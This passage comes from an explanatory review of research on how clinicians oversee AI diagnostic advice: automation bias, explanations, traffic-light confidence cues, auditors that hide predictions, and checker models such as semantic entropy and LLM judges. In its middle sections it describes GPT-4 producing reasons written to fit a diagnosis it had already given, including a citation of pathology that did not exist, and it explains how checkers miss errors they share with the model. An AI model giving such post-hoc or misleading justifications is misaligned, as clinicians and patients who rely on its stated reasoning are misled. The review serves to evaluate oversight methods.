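She adopts half as many of the model's errors, but the advice now does her only half as much good. Suppose instead that a better-aimed signal halves only her acceptance of wrong advice:

−8.0 × 0.50 + 6.0 × 0.15 = −3.1 points

A study that counted only how often she resisted wrong advice would rate the warning and the signal equally.

When a study tests only correct advice, anything that makes people agree with the software more often will look like an improvement. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct. The researchers acknowledge that agreeing with wrong advice has different implications.

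### Explanations from image models

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a study done before language models were common in clinics, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see an image model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, according to The Hospitalist. Each clinician read nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

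With a standard model and explanations, clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points from its baseline. When the model was systematically wrong, their accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce that loss. The explanations revealed the model's flaws by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Clinicians presumably know that low bone density doesn't cause pneumonia, so they may have overlooked the highlighting or not realised what it implied about the prediction.

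Other studies of image explanations found small or uncertain effects. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

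*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* found a pattern closer to the goal with software that recognises genetic syndromes from faces. When the software was wrong, participants' confidence fell by 0.154 on the study's scale with explanations and by 0.056 without them. When it was right, their confidence rose by 0.409 with explanations and by 0.296 without them. Explanations therefore moved confidence in the right direction in both cases, but the standard errors were large, so the differences could be due to chance.

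### Written reasons from a language model

A language model can give its reasons in words, which a clinician can compare with the patient's record. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the form of those reasons matters. In late 2025, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images per case. They typed their diagnoses as free text and had no time limit.

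The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One worked without a model. The other three each saw output from a 2024 version of GPT-4 in a different format: a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasons. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in place.

| Format | GPT-4's main diagnosis correct | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no model (95% confidence interval) | Radiologists followed a right diagnosis | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
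|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last two columns show how the rate varied depending on whether the explanation was correct. For the list, the ranges refer to the diagnosis at the top.

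Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons help physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this in comparison with a list of five diagnoses, but not in comparison with a short answer. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasons as with the short answer. They did better overall with the reasons because they followed correct advice slightly more often and because GPT-4 gave the correct diagnosis in one more case out of 20.

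Even the comparison with the list is uncertain. GPT-4 was wrong in four cases when it gave step-by-step reasons and in seven when it gave a list, so the radiologists in those groups faced different errors, some of which may have been harder to spot.

The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from the accuracy of the advice in two analyses. The first included only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or equally wrong in all three formats. Radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasons, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the short answer, and the step-by-step format had no significant advantage. The second included all the cases and adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a right answer were about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasons as with the short answer, and 2.8 times as high as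 with the list.

Spitzer and colleagues point out that the stricter check removes the cases in which the format could have mattered most. But when they adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills, the step-by-step group's lead over the other two formats was no longer statistically significant. The study therefore justifies further testing of step-by-step reasons but doesn't prove that they direct scrutiny to the right cases.

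One result suggests that radiologists paid little attention to the quality of GPT-4's explanations. When its diagnosis was right but its step-by-step explanation contained an error, they still followed the diagnosis 94.0% of the time. However, they may have recognised the disease from the image without needing the explanation.

The list's poor result matters because many second-opinion tools return a list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop considering others. The radiologists rated all three formats about equally helpful, so asking their opinions would not have revealed the problem.

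### Why the stated reasons may not be the real ones

One case in the study shows why clinicians should be careful with a model's reasons. A 59-year-old woman had a painful mass in an eye that had been blind for years, and scans showed liver masses and enlarged lymph nodes. Surgeons removed the eye to relieve her pain and obtain tissue for a diagnosis. GPT-4's step-by-step output gave the correct diagnosis of melanoma that had spread from the eye.

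The output gave the diagnosis first and the reasons afterwards. Because a language model generates text in order, those reasons can't have led to the diagnosis; the model generated them to fit it. Under the heading "Pathological Confirmation", the output cited the removal of the eye, although the case included no tissue results. A hurried reader could mistake this for laboratory proof.

A developer can have the model write its reasons before its answer. The model then computes its answer from text that includes those reasons, so they can influence it. But a detail elsewhere in the prompt can also have a large effect on the answer without appearing in the reasons, as with the implicit bias that the Mount Sinai researchers described. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that unfaithful explanations (those that don't reflect how the model reached its decision) are of little help in verifying its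 reasoning.

Clinicians can still use a model's reasons as a list of claims to check. If a model says that a patient's liver masses suggest cancer, the clinician can look for the masses on the scan and decide whether the inference is sound. She then knows whether the argument is good, but not whether the model would have given a different answer if the patient had been richer or younger.

### A traffic light for each case

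A confidence signal is quicker to use than an explanation, because the clinician doesn't have to read an argument before deciding how closely to check the advice. In a June 2026 preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested such a signal with 72 physicians already trained in AI. The physicians worked through six vignettes and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

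Half of the trial's design resembles the group's earlier experiment with GPT-4o, but both arms of this trial received the same flawed advice. The control arm saw only the recommendations, while the other arm also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, included to give physicians realistic expectations. The second was a numerical accuracy rating for each case, with a traffic-light colour.

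Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which arm they came from. The difference is better evidence for the cues as a remedy than a comparison between right and wrong advice would be, because every physician had the same kind of advice.

The overall score doesn't show whether the cues directed scrutiny to the right cases. If the six vignettes count equally, the result is the average of two effects:

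(effect with wrong advice + effect with right advice) / 2 = 7.6 points

The cues might have raised scores by 15.2 points when the advice was wrong and left them unchanged when it was right. Or they might have raised scores by 20 points when the advice was wrong and lowered them by 4.8 when it was right, which would mean physicians had become too suspicious of sound recommendations. The difference matters to hospitals because correct advice should be much more common in their clinics than in the trial.

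The trial also can't separate the effects of the two cues. A reminder of ChatGPT's average accuracy is the same for every patient, so it can change a physician's general level of trust, but she can use only the rating for each case to decide which recommendation to check.

Each rating was the mean of three language models' judgements of the advice, rather than a measure of how often ChatGPT had been right about similar patients. The three models came from different families. Other models may fairly easily spot an error that a researcher has inserted, because they had no part in making it. They may be worse at spotting ChatGPT's own errors, since Zöller and colleagues found that models tend to share mistakes. The physician could then see a green light beside wrong advice.

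The share of wrong advice also affects how useful a red light is. Suppose that the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half of all recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, then:

P(wrong | red) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 89%

If only 5% are wrong, then:

P(wrong | red) = (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%

In the second setting, seven out of ten red lights are false alarms, although the signal has not changed. Physicians who notice this may start to ignore the red lights. The lights could still save time, since they would appear on only 13.5% of recommendations, including four-fifths of the wrong ones, but physicians would have to keep responding to them for months, not just for six vignettes.

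### Training and forced reflection

Everyone in the traffic-light trial had been trained to use language models. ClinicalTrialsFinder lists at least ten hours of instruction, including hands-on practice, as a condition of entry. The signal therefore had an effect on physicians who were already trained, and its effect on untrained physicians might be larger or smaller.

In the group's earlier trial, published in *NEJM AI*, physicians remained vulnerable to wrong advice after a 20-hour course. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), Akhtar's registration of the trial, specified that all participants would first learn about the models' capabilities, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output. Because the trial included no untrained physicians, it could not show whether the course helped. The 14-point gap between physicians given correct advice and those given flawed advice might have been larger without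 training, or the same.

To find out, researchers would need four groups: trained and untrained physicians, each with either right or flawed advice. They could then calculate:

effect of training on the gap = gap among untrained physicians − gap among trained physicians

To count as a success, the course would have to help physicians do better with flawed advice without making them do worse with correct advice. A smaller gap in performance between the two would not be enough, because a course that taught physicians to ignore the model would also shrink it.

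Cognitive forcing, a more specific remedy, makes clinicians stop at a set point and reconsider, for example by asking what else could explain the findings. In another version, they record their own answer before seeing the model's. The idea is older than language models, and its record is mixed. Sherbino and colleagues taught such strategies to medical students during an emergency medicine rotation (*Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, 2014). These students made about as many biased errors on test cases as students who had not been taught the strategies.

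That trial tested whether students would remember to use a strategy they had learned. Software can require the step every time, so a well-designed on-screen prompt might work even if teaching doesn't. The CORA experiment required every physician to judge citations, with no comparison group that skipped this step, so it can't show whether the step helped.

Many published recommendations go beyond this evidence. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* examined earlier reviews and found that they generally presented education, explanations and human oversight as design principles without evaluating whether these worked. It notes that researchers have tested cognitive forcing in individual experiments on overreliance.

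### Hiding the advice most likely to mislead

Software could hide recommendations that are likely to be wrong, so that clinicians judge those cases without its advice. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an earlier study of this strategy as evidence that it can reduce automation bias.

Hiding advice also removes useful corrections. In the imaginary hospital, let h be the share of misleading answers that the software hides, and k the share of useful corrections that it hides by mistake. With the same acceptance rates as before (50% of corrections and 30% of errors):

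change in total error = −4.0 × (1 − k) + 1.8 × (1 − h)

If the software hides half of the misleading answers and a tenth of the corrections, the clinician's error rate falls by 2.7 points, compared with 2.2 if she sees every answer. If it hides half of the misleading answers and three-tenths of the corrections, the rate falls by only 1.9 points. Hiding answers helps only if the share of misleading answers hidden (h) is more than about 2.2 times the share of corrections hidden (k). That may be difficult to achieve, because a model is often uncertain about hard cases, and the clinician is most likely to need help with those cases too.

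Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) simulated the strategy in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaborative performance*, using emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Their model, a set of decision trees rather than a language model, predicted whether a patient would die or need intensive care, and whether a discharged patient would return within 30 days. A second program, called an auditor, identified predictions likely to be wrong or uncertain, and the software hid them.

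The researchers took the clinicians' original decisions from the records, then used rules to simulate how the clinicians would respond to the model. The simulated clinicians always accepted a prediction of a worse outcome if the patient was elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint. For other patients, they accepted such predictions 20% of the time. They never accepted a prediction that a patient was less ill than they had thought.

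The table gives the area under the curve, which measures how well a rating separates patients who have an outcome from those who don't. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The last column covers three versions of the auditor.

| Prediction and hospital | Clinicians alone | Model alone | Clinicians see every prediction | Software hides some predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
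| Return within 30 days, Nashville | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Return within 30 days, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |
| Intensive care or death, Nashville | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Intensive care or death, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |

When clinicians were better than the model, hiding some predictions prevented most or all of the harm from bad advice. But switching the model off would have worked about as well. In Boston it would have worked better, and in Nashville the best auditor improved on clinicians alone by only 0.009. When the model was better than the clinicians, hiding predictions lost much of its benefit. The researchers also simulated a model that was right 95% of the time, and clinicians always did best when they saw all its predictions. Hospitals therefore have less to gain from hiding predictions as models improve.

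These results depend on who was more accurate, which hospital records measure imperfectly. If a triage nurse correctly rated a patient as critically ill and fast treatment kept him out of intensive care, her rating would look like a mistake in the records. The simulated clinicians' fixed rules also determined how much they relied on the model. Brown and colleagues varied the 20% acceptance rate and found largely consistent results, but did not test removing individual rules.

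Hiding advice could also make care less equal. If a model is less accurate for one group, an auditor might hide most of its advice for that group, and only other patients would benefit. In Brown and colleagues' simulation with the realistic model, however, gaps in error rates between groups by race, age and sex were often smaller when the software hid some predictions than when clinicians saw them all.

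Real clinicians may also draw conclusions from a blank screen, which the simulated ones could not do. If they learn that the software hides doubtful advice, they may assume that any advice they see is correct and give less scrutiny to the errors that the auditor misses. They might instead stop looking at the advice because it appears only some of the time.

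## Can software catch errors before a clinician sees them?

Software has to identify doubtful advice before it can hide it or mark it in colour. It can look for support in medical sources, compare several answers to the same question, or have another model check the answer. It can then block a doubtful answer, pass the case to a person or prompt the model to try again. A hospital can apply these checks to every output, including those a busy doctor would approve without reading closely.

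### Answers drawn from retrieved documents

Retrieval adds passages from medical sources or the patient's record to the model's input before it answers. The software can then delete any citation that isn't among the documents it retrieved. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, every AI tool except OpenEvidence returned some invented references. The researchers suggest that OpenEvidence may find its citations through a search instead of generating them. Perplexity also searches the web but still returned some invented references, so a search step alone doesn't guarantee real ones.

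A model can also misread a genuine document. In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) gave three models the text of 97 randomised trials and asked them to rate each trial's risk of bias and explain every rating. Here, bias means a flaw in a trial's design or conduct that could distort its result, not unequal treatment of patient groups.

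To check the explanations, the researchers' software split each trial report into overlapping passages and picked the five that best matched the wording of the model's claim. GPT-5 then classified the claim as supported, contradicted, not found or out of scope. The passages supported only 60–65% of claims across GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5.

Many of the ratings were correct anyway. When the researchers reduced the ratings to two categories, GPT-5 agreed with human reviewers about the overall risk of bias in every trial. But the passages supported only about 63% of those ratings, a problem that a test scoring only the ratings would have missed.

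Ashoo reasonably cites this study as evidence that doctors need to do considerable checking, but the figures don't mean that more than a third of the claims were false. A claim also counted as unsupported if the search had missed the part of the report containing its evidence, and the support rate rose substantially when the checker received five passages instead of one. In addition, GPT-5 judged its own claims along with those of the other two models.

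Bad references are a useful warning sign, but they don't identify every wrong answer. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 answered 159 of 203 orthopaedic exam questions correctly. The researchers checked the references for all 44 wrong answers and 44 of the right ones. They found fabricated or misrepresented references in 50% of the wrong answers and 15.9% of the right ones. If those right answers were typical, software that blocked every answer with a bad reference would stop 22 wrong answers and about 25 right ones, but let through the other 22 wrong answers.

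### Disagreement between repeated answers

Software can also test an answer without consulting any source. It sends the model the same question several times, at a temperature high enough for the answers to differ, and measures how much their meanings vary. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature* in 2024, introduced a measure of this variation.

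The software first sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning. "5 mg once a day" and "one 5 mg tablet daily" belong together because each implies the other. If p is the share of answers in a group, the semantic entropy is:

H = −Σ p log p

The symbol Σ means that the software adds up p log p for all the groups. Suppose a clinician asks for the starting dose of a drug. Out of ten answers, eight give 5 mg, one gives 10 mg and one gives 2.5 mg. With natural logarithms:

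H = −(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.64

If the answers instead split four, three and three, the entropy is higher:

H = −(0.4 × ln 0.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.3 × ln 0.3) ≈ 1.09

A hospital that set its limit at 0.8 would show the clinician the first answer and flag the second. However, the score measures only disagreement. If a question has several good answers, such as three suitable painkillers, the model may vary between them and get a high score without making a mistake.

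The opposite failure, missing a false answer, is more dangerous. If the model gives the same false dose all ten times, there is one group with p = 1, and H = −1 × ln 1 = 0. A true answer repeated ten times gets the same score. Sebastian Farquhar, one of the method's developers, acknowledged this in a University of Oxford statement (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

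In Vohra's experiment with missing images, Claude Opus 4.7 diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 responses about one patient's mole. The entropy is between 0.23 and 0.33, depending on how the other six responses are grouped. The invented cancer diagnosis would therefore look more certain than the 5 mg dose in the first example. The majority filter that Lopez and colleagues tested can also miss errors like this, because it keeps whatever the model repeats most often.

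Ten answers also take about ten times as much computing as one. The Decoder's *Researchers develop low-cost method to detect AI hallucinations* describes a method from Oxford, semantic entropy probes, that needs less computing. A probe estimates the entropy from the model's internal signals while the model produces a single answer. Because the probe estimates the same quantity, it should also miss errors that the model makes consistently.

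### A second model as checker

A checker model receives the question, the first model's answer and usually some reference material. It compares them and returns a score or a verdict such as "supported" or "contradicted". *Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues, 2025) presents CHECK, a system that combines such a checker with a statistical detector.

In one study, the model Llama 3.3 70B answered 15 questions about each of 100 clinical trials, which a later version of the work describes as important cancer trials. It answered every question three times, with a different amount of information each time. A checker then compared the answers with a database of trial summaries.

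| What the model received | True | Hallucinated | Neither supported nor contradicted | Checker's verdicts conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title of the trial | 38% | 31% | 29% | 2% |
| Full trial record | 78% | 3.6% | 16% | 2.4% |
| Prepared summary | 97% | 0.3% | 2% | 0.7% |

The model's hallucination rate fell from 31% to 0.3% because it was given a summary instead of just a title. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues credit CHECK with the drop, but the result is better evidence for supplying sources than for checking answers.

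The study's evidence for supplying sources also has a weakness, because the same Llama model wrote the summaries, answered questions from them and judged the answers against them. If a summary understated a drug's side effects, the answer could repeat the mistake and the model would mark it as true. Human reviewers checked samples of the summaries and verdicts, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

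The detector works without the summaries. It passes the finished answer through five language models and records the probability each one assigns to every token. If a model's probabilities are spread over many possible tokens, that model is uncertain. If one model assigns a statement a high probability and the others don't, the statement may be a hallucination specific to that model. A classifier trained on labelled examples turns these patterns into a probability of hallucination.

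The detector's area under the curve was 0.95–0.96, where 1 means perfect separation of hallucinated answers from true ones. The later version, *Learning the Phenotype of Medical Hallucinations*, reports 0.95–0.98 on a wider set of tasks and models, including GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5.

These scores may be higher than a hospital would get. For the trial questions, the true examples came mostly from answers based on summaries and the false ones from answers based on titles, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise answers written with little information. It also did well on medical exam questions, which suggests it learned more than that. In a test on health conversations, GPT-4o produced the false examples by rewriting good answers, and errors inserted on request may be easier to detect than accidental ones.

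*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) compared a checker model with physicians on 1,285 exchanges between surgical patients and an assistant at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. The physicians and the checker each sorted the exchanges into four categories, based on whether the question was within the assistant's scope and whether the assistant had responded properly. They agreed on 93.1% of exchanges. Cohen's kappa was 0.85, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

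The physicians judged 357 responses (27.8%) to be wrong. The checker caught 322 of these and passed 35, but it also rejected 50 good responses. If patients had seen only the responses it passed, 3.8% of them (35 of 913) would have been wrong. That would be a large improvement, but the checker ran only afterwards, and some of the errors were probably obvious, such as responses counted as wrong because the assistant had failed to find any information.

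Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries*, found much weaker agreement. Six models summarised the records of 30 patients in Moscow, and groups of three radiologists agreed on scores for each summary. Six checkers, one of which had also written some of the summaries, then scored them. Kendall's coefficient, a measure of agreement between rankings, ranged from 0.49 to 0.66 overall. That sounds moderate, but with two raters (here a checker and the radiologists' agreed score) the coefficient W translates roughly into:

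correlation = 2W − 1

The correlations ranged from about −0.02 to 0.32. The scores also depended on the scale. One checker listed the same faults in a summary both times, but scored its completeness 6 out of 7 on one scale and 4 out of 10 on another.

The tasks may explain much of the difference. The Mayo checker compared short responses with approved guidance and sorted them into defined categories, using instructions that the researchers had refined on 132 practice questions. The Moscow checkers were smaller models that graded summaries of long records on qualities such as relevance and completeness. A hospital is therefore more likely to get useful results by asking a checker whether a drug instruction matches the approved leaflet than by asking for a general quality score.

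### Mistakes that the author and the checker share

A software checker, like a clinician, is less useful the more its errors overlap with the model's. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and a checker that answers the same questions itself also gets 10% wrong. If their errors are independent, the checker has the right answer for about 90 of the model's 100 errors and can flag those 90. If it repeats half of the model's errors, it can flag at most 50.

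Zöller and colleagues found that models tend to make the same mistakes. This may be because developers train them on much of the same text. If many websites give an outdated dose, several models may all rate it as likely, and CHECK's detector will then not flag it.

CHECK uses its database to catch such cases. If the database contradicts an answer that the detector accepts, CHECK sends the answer to a human, because the models may have learned a false fact. This works only if the database is correct and covers the question.

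The Mayo assistant and its checker both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet the checker caught 90% of the wrong responses. Access to approved guidance may have helped the checker find errors that the assistant made when it lacked the right passage. Collaco and colleagues didn't test a checker from another family of models, so their study can't show whether such a checker would have caught more of the 35 wrong responses that this one missed.

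### Withholding the least certain answers

Software can use any of these scores to decide which answers a clinician should see. In selective answering, it ranks the model's answers by uncertainty and either withholds the most uncertain ones or passes those cases to a person.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. The software withholds the 200 least certain, which include 60 of the errors. The remaining 800 answers contain 40 errors, so the error rate falls from 10% to 5%. Withholding 200 answers at random would remove only about 20 errors and leave the rate at about 10%.

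The software also withholds 140 correct answers, and clinicians still have to handle all 200 cases. If they get 20% of them wrong working without the model, they add 40 errors, for a total of 80. If the cases are hard and they get 35% wrong, they add 70, for a total of 110. Handing over the cases reduces total errors only if clinicians get fewer than 30% of them wrong, because the model itself got 30% wrong (60 of 200).

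In 2023, Dvijotham and colleagues described an early system that takes the clinician's accuracy into account. It worked with programs that read mammograms and chest X-rays, not with language models. The developers gave it past cases with the program's score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed result, and it learned at which scores the program had been more reliable than the clinician. When a new image received such a score, the system accepted the program's reading; otherwise, it deferred to the clinician. A language model's list of diagnoses is harder to handle this way because it contains many claims and has no single score.

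Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues used CHECK to rank GPT-4o's answers to medical exam questions by their probability of hallucination. Among the 30% of answers with the lowest risk, more than 96% were correct. Among the riskiest 40%, between 70% and 87% were correct, depending on the risk band, so a hospital that withheld all the answers in this group would lose far more right answers than wrong ones.

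The researchers instead had GPT-4o answer the riskiest 40% of questions 12 times each and took a majority vote. Its overall accuracy rose from 90.9% to 92.1%. They report a total improvement of five points, but they measure it from GPT-4o's score of 87.7% without step-by-step reasoning. Most of that gain came from the reasoning, and CHECK's ranking added only about 1.2 points.

A hospital might also want to withhold every answer with less than a 90% chance of being right. This requires the model's confidence to be calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. If a model assigns 95% confidence to all 1,000 of its answers but 100 are wrong, a 90% cutoff lets all 100 errors through.

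Script concordance tests provide some evidence that models are overconfident. A participant reads a vignette with a possible diagnosis, then receives a new finding and rates how much more or less likely it makes that diagnosis. For example, if a doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung, a normal oxygen level should make her slightly less sure without ruling out a clot. The score depends on how closely the rating matches an expert panel's. AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reports a study in which models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, often scored worse than senior residents because of overconfidence.

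This is a good reason not to rely on a model's stated confidence. It doesn't show that semantic entropy or CHECK's detector would fail, because they calculate uncertainty from repeated answers or token probabilities. A hospital can test any of these scores by recording how often answers in each score range are correct, and would need to repeat the test when the model changes.

### What the methods do about omissions and bias

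Most of these methods test what the output contains, so they are better at catching hallucinations than omissions or bias.

| Method | Hallucination | Omission | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Exposes invented citations but can miss misread sources | Can supply a missing fact, but the model may still leave it out | May help if a retrieved guideline sets the same care for both groups |
| Repeated answers | Catches false statements that vary | Can reveal a fact that only some answers include | Misses a consistent difference between groups |
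| Second model | Catches errors that it doesn't share | Needs a list of what the output should contain | Needs matched patients to compare |
| Withholding uncertain answers | Removes errors that have high uncertainty scores | Misses confident omissions | Misses confident but unequal advice |

A checker that goes through a summary sentence by sentence can approve every sentence even if the summary leaves out a penicillin allergy. To catch the omission, the software has to start from the patient's record, list the facts that matter and look for each one in the summary. It may not pick the same facts a doctor would. The radiologists in Moscow gave the summaries an average of 4.4 out of 5 for grammar and terminology but only 3.26 for completeness, and the checkers' completeness scores often matched the radiologists' poorly.

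Even a perfect measure of consistency can miss bias. Suppose a model recommends a CT scan in all ten answers about a wealthy patient and blood tests in all ten about a poor patient with the same pain. The semantic entropy is zero for both patients. Only a counterfactual test, which changes the patient's income and nothing else, would reveal the difference.

Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of test in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*. Their software altered details such as a patient's background, language or emotional tone and checked whether the advice from 15 models changed. A hospital could run such an audit before adopting a model and after each update.

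### When the final diagnosis is right but the route is unsafe

A filter that checks only the final diagnosis can miss harmful advice earlier in a patient's stay. Chen and colleagues tested for this in their replay of cardiology admissions. At each of 457 decision points, an AI system recommended tests, treatment and whether to keep the patient in hospital, without seeing the doctors' opinions. Physicians then rated how much harm a sample of the decisions could cause if someone acted on them.

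GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable final diagnosis in 91.6% of its runs, but 35.2% of those runs included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. A check of the final diagnosis would therefore approve about 92 of every 100 runs, including about 32 with at least one unsafe decision.

Across the systems, the most common failure was omitting an urgent action, such as giving a drug on the first day to prevent blood clots. Physicians rated 23% of decisions at admission as potentially unsafe, and 29% of those at the last point before discharge, even though more results had arrived by then.

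Software would have to check each decision before anyone acted on it, and current checkers may not be good enough at judging harm. The checker in this study, Qwen3.8-27B, rated 50.0% of decisions across three sets of cases as potentially unsafe, while physicians rated 23.5% that way. The checker and the physicians agreed little beyond chance (Cohen's kappa 0.21). A hospital that used this checker would interrupt its clinicians on half of all decisions, often without good reason. The physicians' ratings are also an uncertain standard, because when ten people with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 errors, they often disagreed about which ones could cause serious harm.

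Chen and colleagues also tested whether the system could fix an error once someone had caught it. It did so in 24.8% of cases when they told it only that its decision had been rejected and that it should reconsider, and in 73.6% when they explained the problem, the right action and the reason. A high entropy score is more like the simple rejection, because it shows that the answers disagree but not which one is right.

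However, after the fuller corrections, the system made a new, unrelated and potentially unsafe decision within the next two decision points in 30.2% of cases, compared with 19.7% after a bare rejection. One possible reason is that the system kept relying on the correction after new test results had made it out of date. Software that sends an error back for repair therefore also has to check the decisions that follow.

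## What happens to oversight in working clinics?

Chen and colleagues used past cardiology admissions, so no patient was waiting for an answer. In a working clinic, a correction helps only if it reaches the clinician before the patient leaves. She may be interrupted, and the model may receive her notes half finished. The manager who asks her to check its output may also want her to see more patients.

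Nearly a third of US hospitals had generative AI built into their electronic records in 2024, and another quarter planned to add it within a year, according to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. Evidence from real patients is scarce. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 review that found 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, of which only 19 were prospective randomised trials with real patient data.

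Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer with a three-year diploma, who diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor.

### A tool that clinicians had to ask for

In February 2024, Penda added an AI Consult button to its record software. Pressing it sent the patient's notes to an OpenAI model, which returned advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Clinicians mainly used the button for difficult or unclear cases and often skipped it when a case looked familiar. A clinician who is confident of a wrong diagnosis has no reason to ask for help, so Obong’o and colleagues suggest looking for alternatives to a tool that works only on request.

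*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had used the tool. Physicians found hallucinations in 3.4% of them. In one, the model expanded "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision". In another, it treated an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal in Nairobi, about 1,800 metres above sea level. A local clinician could easily spot either mistake.

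The reviewers also found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%), most often for an unsuitable medicine. They judged that clinicians had adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 of these cases and partly in 42. By contrast, when the clinicians' own first notes contained a risk to the patient, as they often did, the final notes removed or reduced it in only about a fifth of cases.

Clinicians may therefore have taken up harmful advice more readily than helpful advice, but the records can't show their reasons. If a clinician had already planned to prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic and the model also recommended it, her final note would contain the harmful advice even if she had ignored the model. The study also covered only AI Consult's longest type of response, which clinicians chose in about one in ten of the visits where they used the tool. They preferred a one-paragraph summary,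 which may contain different errors.

### Alerts that appear without a request

In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with automatic checks, which *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* describes (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). When a clinician fills in an important field, such as the diagnosis or medicines, and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that she can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, though she can keep her original plan.

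The model receives the clinician's diagnosis before commenting on it. Lopez and colleagues found that GPT-4o was especially easy to steer by giving it a diagnosis first, so it may miss some of the mistakes it is meant to catch.

Penda had trouble with when and how often alerts appeared. In early tests, the check ran when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Acknowledging one red alert could also trigger another, causing a loop of pop-ups. Alerts about missing details in the patient's history appeared so often that Penda loosened the criteria. After the launch, responses slowed because so many clinicians were using the tool at once, and engineers had to rework the code to bring the average response time below three seconds. Some clinicians were used to writing their notes after the patient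 had gone for medicines, so Penda coached them to write during the visit.

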